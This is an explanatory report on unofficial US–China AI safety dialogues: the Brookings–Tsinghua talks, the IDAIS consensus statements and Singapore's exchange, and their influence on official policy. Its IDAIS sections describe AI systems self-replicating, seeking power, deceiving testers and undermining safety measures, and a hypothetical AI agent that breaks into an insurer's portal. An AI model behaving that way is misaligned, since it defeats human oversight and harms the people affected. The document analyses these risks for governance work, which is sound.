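# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety and careers in them

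## What Track II talks are and how the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety are meetings where scientists, former officials and policy researchers from the two countries discuss the dangers of AI without authority to speak for their governments. Diplomats call such meetings Track II. Two have the fullest public records. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere since October 2023. Both are meant to give governments ideas that officials lack the time or freedom to develop themselves. Running such talks has also become a line of work that requires particular skills and carries particular risks.

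### The three tracks

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term "Track II" in 1981 to distinguish unofficial contacts from professional diplomacy, which he called Track I. The US and Chinese governments held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and by November 2026 they were moving ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. Brookings' online event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covered both.

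Track 1.5 talks bring together serving officials, who attend in a private capacity, and people outside government. One such dialogue took place in Beijing on August 25, 2026, with AI on its agenda. Chinese government agencies and think tanks met with American participants, including the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

Strictly defined, Track II talks involve only people who do not represent their governments. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), reserves the term for meetings with no government participation, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines it in nearly the same way. In practice, the term is used more loosely for talks in which nobody speaks for a state, even if officials attend. The Brookings–Tsinghua organizers, for example, call their dialogue Track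 II but invite official observers, and a researcher from the US military's National Defense University has moderated one of its sessions.

George Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, described Track II diplomacy as a way to explore options "without committing anyone to anything." R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, made a similar case in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He argued that participants can test where two countries' policies might overlap, and that both governments can deny any connection with an idea if it turns out badly. He also argued that officials depend on outsiders because they don't have time to sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write a fifty-page study of each question.

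Because they are unofficial, participants also can't negotiate or make promises. As US Secretary of State in the 1980s, Shultz distrusted Track II because it might confuse other countries about the US position, and more than once he had officials tell a foreign government that the United States was not involved in a private initiative. This limit came up at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), when a journalist asked how the American and Chinese militaries differed in their use of AI. Nobody answered at first, and then Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the dialogue's war games, pointed out that no one on the panel could speak for either military.

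### How the dialogue began

The Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, told the January 2025 audience that the idea came from a July 2019 conference in Beijing, where CISS held a session on AI. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the two institutions held their first round that October. Fu led the Chinese side. Zheng reported in *China-US relations* (South China Morning Post) that the American side was led by John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings.

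Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. First, there was talk of an AI arms race after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI out of worry about the other, with no channel for explaining what it was doing. Second, Meserole believed that the useful norms on nuclear weapons had formed between two powers and then spread, so starting with two countries seemed more promising than starting globally.

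The first three rounds lasted a day each. According to Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), they took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, once the pandemic had stopped travel, online in October 2020. Later in-person meetings have taken place in third countries, where neither team is at home. Brookings calls these countries neutral, which describes Bali and Dubai better than Munich, the most frequent venue on record, because Germany is in NATO. The February meetings in Munich fall close to the city's annual security conference, and the organizers planned the 2025 round as a side meeting to it.

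Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They averaged a little over two rounds a year and continued through a pandemic and three US presidential terms.

### One round, from invitation to briefing

*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) gives the best short account of the method. The two institutions settle participants, venue, topics and format together. Xiao Qian described a pool of more than 20 experts on the Chinese side, who cannot all attend every round but meet among themselves in between. Full meetings have brought together more than 30 people from both countries, and more than 40 in February 2026. Speakers and moderators at the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, included the head of geopolitics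 and security at the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese professor of military law, and researchers from several think tanks (CISS, 2024). Neither institution has published criteria for choosing its team or said whether its government sees or can object to the names.

The agenda has moved with the technology. In 2019 and 2020 the teams worked on four questions about AI-enabled weapons:

- whether some targets or regions should be off limits to them;
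- how proportionality and human oversight could prevent escalation;
- whether some data should be off limits for training them;
- what the two countries should do about international norms.

The main subject of the thirteenth round, held in Dubai in November 2025, was a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers (CISS, 2025). At the fourteenth, held in Munich in February 2026, participants discussed the loss of human control over AI systems and the misuse of AI by non-state actors (CISS, 2026).

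Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that a conversation about advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal capabilities that one side meant to keep secret. The Brookings and Tsinghua organizers have not said publicly how they screen topics for these risks.

For the early rounds, each team wrote memos, which remain private, and sent them to the other in advance. Meserole thought the most valuable were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand the flaws in military AI and will deploy it anyway, they have a reason to cut corners on safety too. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo in which the other side correctly describes those flaws removes that reason for the people who read it.

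The Bali meeting, the easiest to reconstruct, lasted two days. Participants compared definitions of 23 terms, discussed AI companies in both countries, considered what the official talks should cover, and planned the next phase of their own project. They also split into groups for a simulated crisis, which Schneider ran, and reviewed their progress in a closing session. Meserole considered the dinners and side conversations outside the formal program very important, and thought the project was lucky to have held two rounds in person before the pandemic moved it online.

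Schneider's games began as short hypothetical cases, meant to pull people away from prepared positions. For example, an AI-enabled weapon might fire by accident, or AI-generated disinformation might spread during a crisis. Schneider wrote each case so that readers couldn't tell which country had made the mistake. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The two delegations also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found the differences between their drafts informative because they showed what each delegation feared most.

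The project publishes slowly after its meetings. Its first publications, paired essays by Fu and Allen, appeared in December 2020, 14 months after the first round, though Meserole remembered the gap as "a few years". Since then the public output has consisted of commentaries, glossaries, research reports and short notices from CISS after individual rounds. The notices give dates, topics and a few names, but not who argued what or where a discussion broke down. The organizers have released no minutes.

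The last step, reporting to government, matters most to anyone who hopes to influence policy, and it is the least visible. Xiao and Zhu report that both think tanks sent summary reports to government departments and kept them informed of progress. This is a standard form of transfer, the movement of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into government. The public record does not show which departments received the reports, what the reports contained, or what anyone did next.

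### The glossaries

Early in the project, the participants could not always tell whether they disagreed or were using words differently, so they set up a terminology working group. Xiao Qian said they took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers, including China and the United States, had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

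Each side wrote its own glossary, though the result is often described as a shared one. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, many of them from Defense Department documents. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese definitions, which draw on military reference works, national standards and Chinese submissions to the United Nations. The American text includes a disclaimer of any official standing. Xiao and Zhu write of a "consensus on 25 terms," which can hardly mean 25 common definitions, because the two documents differ on important points. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, described the aim as "understanding why we define things differently," according to China Daily.

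The American and Chinese glossaries differ most clearly on autonomous weapons. The American glossary has one broad category, while the Chinese glossary divides such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and lists five features that a system should have, at a minimum, to count as unacceptable.

| Feature | Autonomous weapon in the Brookings glossary | "Unacceptable" autonomous weapon in the CISS glossary |
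|---|---|---|
| Human role after activation | The system can pick and attack targets with no further input, even if an operator is supervising | No human intervention or control during the whole mission |
| Stopping the weapon | A system with an override still counts | Nobody can end the mission once it has begun |
| Lethality | Not part of the definition | Carries enough force to kill |
| Choice of target | Not limited to indiscriminate systems | Kills regardless of conditions, setting or target |
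| Learning | Not part of the definition | Learns and extends its own functions beyond what humans can predict |

A drone that finds and strikes targets by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese test it is not an unacceptable one, because a person can end the mission. If a Chinese delegate declares support for a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American with the Pentagon's definition in mind may wrongly hear an offer to give up drones of this kind. The ban would cover only machines with all five features in the Chinese test, and few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. A Chinese official who reads that the United States is developing autonomous weapons may likewise picture an unstoppable machine when the document is about a supervised drone.

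A glossary keeps two delegations from announcing an agreement that would fail as soon as someone tried to apply it, but it cannot settle whether the drone should be legal.

The American and Chinese definitions of "meaningful human control" also differ, though by less. The American entry requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have trained on a properly tested weapon. The Chinese authors note that the phrase is not an official military term, and take it to mean that a human confirms the action at critical points, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. A weapon could therefore meet the Chinese definition even if the operator confirming the strike was badly informed.

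The two sides have continued to define terms, with more attention to AI risks. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 risk-related terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary the next month and one more in January 2026.

### What the two teams agreed on, and what slowed them down

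In April 2024, shortly before the first official talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* described the experts' points of agreement. They thought the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm out of scale with the military gain), and that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control." They also agreed that humans must make, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that a glossary was needed.

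Fu and Allen had already published the points on law and oversight in December 2020. Over the next three years or so, the public list gained only the nuclear principle and the glossary. That is slow, though the nuclear principle is far more specific than the other points. The point on oversight is weaker than it looks, since the glossaries published four months later show how differently the two sides understand human control. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the nuclear principle in November 2024, but that does not by itself show that the dialogue influenced them.

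Participants have described several obstacles to progress. Edelman said that neither government trusts the other on AI, and that the talks rest on a shared interest in avoiding an accidental conflict. Xiao Qian spoke of trust among the experts themselves, which is easier to build, but said each new batch of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold. Schneider said Washington had published policies on military AI that the teams could discuss, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from Beijing. Xiao and Zhu add that, after years of work, the two sides still disagreed about the line between autonomy and intelligence in a weapon.

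Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings who has taken part for seven years, called progress "very jagged." Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the work jumps ahead. This may well be accurate, but a failing dialogue could also fit that description for quite a long time, and nearly all of the evidence comes from people who organize or attend the talks.

### A channel that writes recommendations

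The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. This dialogue aims for a different product, a joint text. Former officials, scholars and people from industry met in Beijing for its eighth round on October 28–31, 2025, and issued one under the heading "Consensus Agreement." The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) contains the text and lists the members of both delegations at the end.

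AI is one of several subjects in it, alongside semiconductors, wireless networks and trade controls. The delegations recommend that the two governments agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They also propose talks on methods for testing AI models that would work in both countries, and a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI that would include the leading AI laboratories. The delegations ran into a vocabulary problem that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams would recognize. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security," which American specialists treat as separate fields.

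The agreement is not binding, but an official who takes a proposal from it knows that people on both sides have accepted the wording. Readers of the parallel glossaries don't have that assurance, but they can see where the two sides differ, whereas a consensus text tends to omit anything one delegation refused to accept.

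## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety also end in a signed text, but most signatories are scientists, and they do not sit in national delegations. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Later meetings were held in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum (SAIF) runs the series. It started as a project of the research organization FAR.AI, which announced SAIF's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

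### From a meeting to a public statement

The meetings last two to four days. At the Beijing meeting on March 10 and 11, 2024, participants spent the first day on safety research and possible forms of regulation, and ended it with a consensus statement. The next day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name any of them.

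In Venice that September, the scientists spent the first half of the program drafting a statement. Former heads of state and other policy specialists then joined to hear it, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One of them, former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the statement. The Berggruen Institute, which had helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, co-hosted the event. In Shanghai, the scientists again finished by meeting Chinese officials and technology executives.

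The organizers seem to have timed the release of the first statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, dates the meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, to October 18–20, 2023, but the organizers released the statement on October 31, just before the summit.

IDAIS is fast for unofficial diplomacy. The Beijing statement was public within a week, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams took 14 months to publish anything. But a text that two dozen people can agree on in a day has to be fairly general, and the organizers' accounts do not show what the participants dropped to reach agreement.

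### Who signs

Some signatories are not academics. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) signed in Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference describes CAICT as a state-affiliated think tank with an important role in Chinese standard-setting and policy advice. (Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organization whose chief executive also signed.) Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also signed in Shanghai, and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI had signed earlier statements. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

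Company employees began signing the statements at the second meeting, in Beijing, where the signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. No one from a Western AI developer signed until the Venice meeting, where Sam Bowman of Anthropic did. SAIF says on its *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

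The series also extends beyond the United States and China. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, work in Canada. An official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development signed at Ditchley Park. A senior official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed in Venice, so that meeting was not Track II in the strict sense.

Someone who signed a statement may not have attended the meeting in person. Hinton signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI believes that he first visited China in July 2025, 16 months later.

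Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part in the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines, Silicon UK reported. But the conveners choose whom to invite, and several invitees had already warned publicly about extreme risks. The agreement is good evidence that some people on both sides share these concerns and can sign the same statement. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese or American AI researchers think in general.

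### The five red lines

IDAIS uses "red line" to mean a behavior or capability that no AI system should have. Its Beijing text, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five red lines, and the signatories called the list incomplete.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or to create one at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | What counts as improvement, and how much human help counts as assistance |
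| Power seeking | A system that acts to "unduly" increase its power and influence | When an increase becomes undue |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that "substantially" increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention | How large an increase, and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | What sum is serious, and how to compare other harms with money |
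| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines | How often it must succeed |

An AI agent that rents extra computing power to finish a task has increased its power, and whether it did so unduly depends on what its operator would have allowed. How much a model helps with weapons depends on the baseline used for comparison. It may add a lot to what a novice could learn from a web search but almost nothing to what a trained virologist already knows.

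The lines also differ in what would count as a violation. A system crosses the replication, cyberattack and deception lines if it has the relevant ability, even if it never uses it, but it crosses the power-seeking line only if it acts. A developer can, at least in principle, test for an ability before release, but no test can guarantee what a system will do later.

The deception line matters most for enforcement because checking the other four depends on models not misleading their testers. If a model can hide what it can do, its developer may run every test honestly and still get the wrong answer. But the other lines are imprecise, which makes this one vague too, since nobody can say precisely when a model has misled its testers about crossing them.

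The 2026 interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found that researchers disagreed about whether red lines work at all, and even supporters thought a threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" was hard to measure. One participant argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. Another worried that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work. A former researcher at a leading AI company was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy."

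The Beijing signatories knew the list was unfinished. They called for methods to put the lines into practice before there was a real risk of a system crossing them.

### The enforcement plan

Governments would begin by requiring developers to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Officials would then know which advanced systems existed in their territory and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would check each country's rules. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

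Developers would have to show convincingly, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The plan's main penalty is exclusion from foreign markets, which would probably be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both have very large home markets, so exclusion would hurt them less than it would hurt a small exporter. They would also have to accept an international auditor's verdict on their own laws. The signatories did not say who would run the audit or give a figure for the registration threshold.

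### A hypothetical breach, tested against the cyberattack line

The cyberattack line would be hard to apply. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a data portal run by a public health insurer without step-by-step human direction, and the direct effects turn out to be minor.

The attack is autonomous, as the Beijing line requires. The line concerns what a system is able to do, so an agent that could have used the same access to cause serious damage has already crossed it, even if it caused none. The effects of this breach are too minor to count as serious losses, unless the exposure of health records is "equivalent harm," and they don't show whether the agent could have done more. Someone would have to test the agent under controlled conditions, after agreeing on what sum counts as a serious loss.

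So the attack probably does not cross the line, but the underlying model may. A regulator could not act on that answer, and a simpler rule would give a clearer one. The World Economic Forum (2025) included breaking into computer systems among its examples of behavior to prohibit, with no minimum loss. The breach of the insurer's portal violates that rule, but so would many trivial intrusions.

AI companies have the same difficulty with their own safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The study's remedy is to translate test results into expected annual harm under stated release conditions. A similar method could put a number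 on "serious", though the two governments would still have to agree on the number.

### From Ditchley Park to Shanghai

The Ditchley signatories had already called for red lines in October 2023, without saying what they should be. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces their statement in full. It called for any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and for governments to cooperate to keep the ability to do this. Five months later, the Beijing group specified the red lines but left out the shutdown rule. Beijing's enforcement plan was less new than it may look, because the Ditchley statement also included mandatory registration, independent audits and the one-third target for safety spending.

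The Venice participants focused on how to enforce the red lines from the Beijing meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly added an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer would do limited testing on a model below the threshold, but for a model above it would have to write a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was built for.

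This is a better design than the Beijing plan because regulators would act before a line is crossed, but it still lacks numbers. The signatories conceded that scientists needed to agree further on the risks and the lines, and that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model. They also softened their funding request, from one third of research budgets to global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of AI research spending.

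Scientists at the Venice meeting also proposed that national safety authorities meet through an international body, report incidents and prepare for emergencies together. The research funds would pay for ways to check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps later another state's, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. These checks would help establish whether someone had kept an agreement, but not what the agreement should prohibit. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, the CISS fellow who worked on the Brookings–Tsinghua terms, includes where to draw red lines among the political questions that verification cannot remove.

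The group met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. Earlier statements had mostly treated extreme risks as a matter for the future, but Concordia AI noted that the Shanghai statement described them as present. The signatories warned that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They came close to saying that AI had crossed the Beijing line on deception, but they did not say that systems did this "consistently," as that line specifies.

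The Shanghai signatories asked again for safety assurance from developers, and for research on systems that are safe by design. They also wanted "global verifiable red lines" for actions that AI must never take. Actions are easier to verify than abilities because they can leave records, while a deceptive system may hide an ability from its testers. But the evidence arrives only after the system has acted.

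Groups outside IDAIS have since called for such lines too. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public campaign, wants an international agreement on lines that are "clear and verifiable." Participants in its workshops converged on six areas, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The same study compared those areas with existing national rules and found that all but one of the prohibitions in the European Union, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan concerned manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Negotiators who wanted to turn the Beijing lines into a treaty would therefore have few national laws to use as models.

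### London and the one-year forecast

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026, with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Ten days before it opened, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026).

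The participants wrote about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their main forecast was that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could still prevent damage on the scale of a whole society. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese.

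The forecast runs until April 2027 and will be hard to score, because the signatories gave no probability and did not say which capabilities they meant. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a similar timescale, warning that AI could reshape cyber capabilities within months, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. Both groups may have been reacting to the same new models, so the agencies' warning may not be independent support for the forecast.

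The London group wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. It wanted a legal compact to back the thresholds because it considered voluntary promises insufficient. It also proposed giving trusted defenders early access to powerful models so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Its priorities for biology included mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and removing dangerous material from the data used to train openly released models.

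These requests are more practical than anything in the Beijing statement, but they are also a retreat from it. In 2024 the signatories held that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In 2026 they wrote that some systems could already execute operations that once took specialists weeks, and asked developers to check the identity of people using the most capable ones. The 2026 English text does not use the words "red line". The Beijing red line would not have covered much of the new danger anyway, because it applied to attacks an AI system carries out on its own, not to those a criminal directs step by step.

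The London text says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, which the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice texts do not. But agreement was probably easier because the text calls on them to act against terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and does not require either government to give up any of its own cyber operations.

Even here, the English and Chinese texts do not quite match. The English definition of non-state actors covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorization, so a private hacking firm working under a government contract could be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds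 of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These figures are rhetorical, and the discrepancy may be a translator's mistake, but the difference in definitions would matter if anyone turned the statement into an agreement.

### Singapore's exchange

Singapore's government runs a different kind of meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. It held the first in spring 2025, a few months after the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration at the Paris AI summit. Euronews (2025) reported that AI companies and participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, took part. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* records that Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, opened the main conference of the second exchange on May 18, 2026.

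The product is a list of research priorities. The first, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025), has 88 authors. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* page attributes the decision to repeat the exercise to how much AI had changed in a year. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. They added work on society's resilience to AI harms and described growth in misuse and incidents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* mentions a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

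A company can support research into testing AI agents without accepting any limit on what it sells, and a government can do so without changing a law. This makes a research agenda much easier to endorse than a red line, but less useful for holding anyone to account. The two kinds of text could still help each other. If researchers learn to measure how much damage an agent could do, regulators will be better able to judge a case like the imagined breach of the health insurer. Some people work on both. Bengio and HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed IDAIS statements and co-wrote the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

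Other organizers ask participants for even less commitment. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists together for a closed workshop on AI safety testing. The published summary attributes no views to individuals, and the organizers warned that not every participant necessarily endorsed all of it. People can speak more freely on those terms, but an official reading the summary cannot tell whether a particular Chinese or American expert accepts a given point.

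## Whether unofficial dialogues influence governments

The organizers of these dialogues want their ideas to reach governments, not just to produce a summary or a signed text. Ideas can reach governments in several ways, and each should leave different evidence.

### How an idea could reach a government

The most direct way for a dialogue to influence a government is to brief its officials, as the Brookings–Tsinghua organizers and the IDAIS participants have both done. A briefing has worked if an official changes a position because of it. An internal memo citing the briefing or an official's own account of what changed would show this, but the public record on the US–China AI dialogues contains neither.

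Dialogues can also supply wording for official texts. A common phrase such as "human control" is weak evidence of this, because officials could have taken it from many places. An unusual threshold, number or definition is better evidence, especially if it appeared first in an unofficial text and the official drafts show when it was added.

Participants may carry ideas from the dialogues with them when they join a government or advise one. Examples of people moving from government into the dialogues are easier to find. Hass and Edelman had both worked in the US government before they joined the talks, and Colin Kahl, who wrote Brookings' April 2024 summary with Hass, had been the Pentagon's policy chief. Their experience may give them access, but it doesn't show that the dialogue influenced anyone. Influence of this kind would require someone to pick up an idea in a dialogue and then argue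 for it inside government.

Finally, unofficial talks can keep people in contact while governments are not speaking. The meetings prove that there was contact, but showing that it mattered would require evidence that officials used those contacts when they resumed talking, or that they resumed sooner or better prepared because of them.

### The official record

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. The two governments met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry.

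The delegations were badly matched. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, but Geopolitechs argues that a calm discussion was already progress given the state of relations.

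In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had its own reasons for the policy, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

After Trump returned to office, chip export controls dominated the two governments' dealings on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander say the governments began turning back toward safety talks with Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to develop best practices for keeping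 powerful models away from non-state actors.

On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

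Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on September 25 that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the next day, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

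On the eve of the next summit, in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plans for the dialogue, under which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On November 20, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

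### Matches with earlier proposals

Most of these steps resemble something that an unofficial dialogue had already discussed or proposed.

| Official step | Earlier unofficial text or meeting | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Shared position of the Brookings–Tsinghua experts, published April 2024 | The United States had adopted the policy in 2022 |
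| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors, May 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua round, February 2026; IDAIS London statement, April 2026 | The Mythos announcement |
| Incident notification, September 2026 | IDAIS Venice statement, September 2024 | Existing crisis hotlines; AI security incidents in mid-2026 |
| Sharing testing methods, November 2026 | US–China digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | AI safety institutes already did such testing |
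| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Fu and Allen's essays, December 2020 | The Pentagon had required human judgment over the use of force since 2012 |

The timing of official steps is consistent with influence from the dialogues, but the dialogues have covered so many subjects that almost any official step would have a precedent in them.

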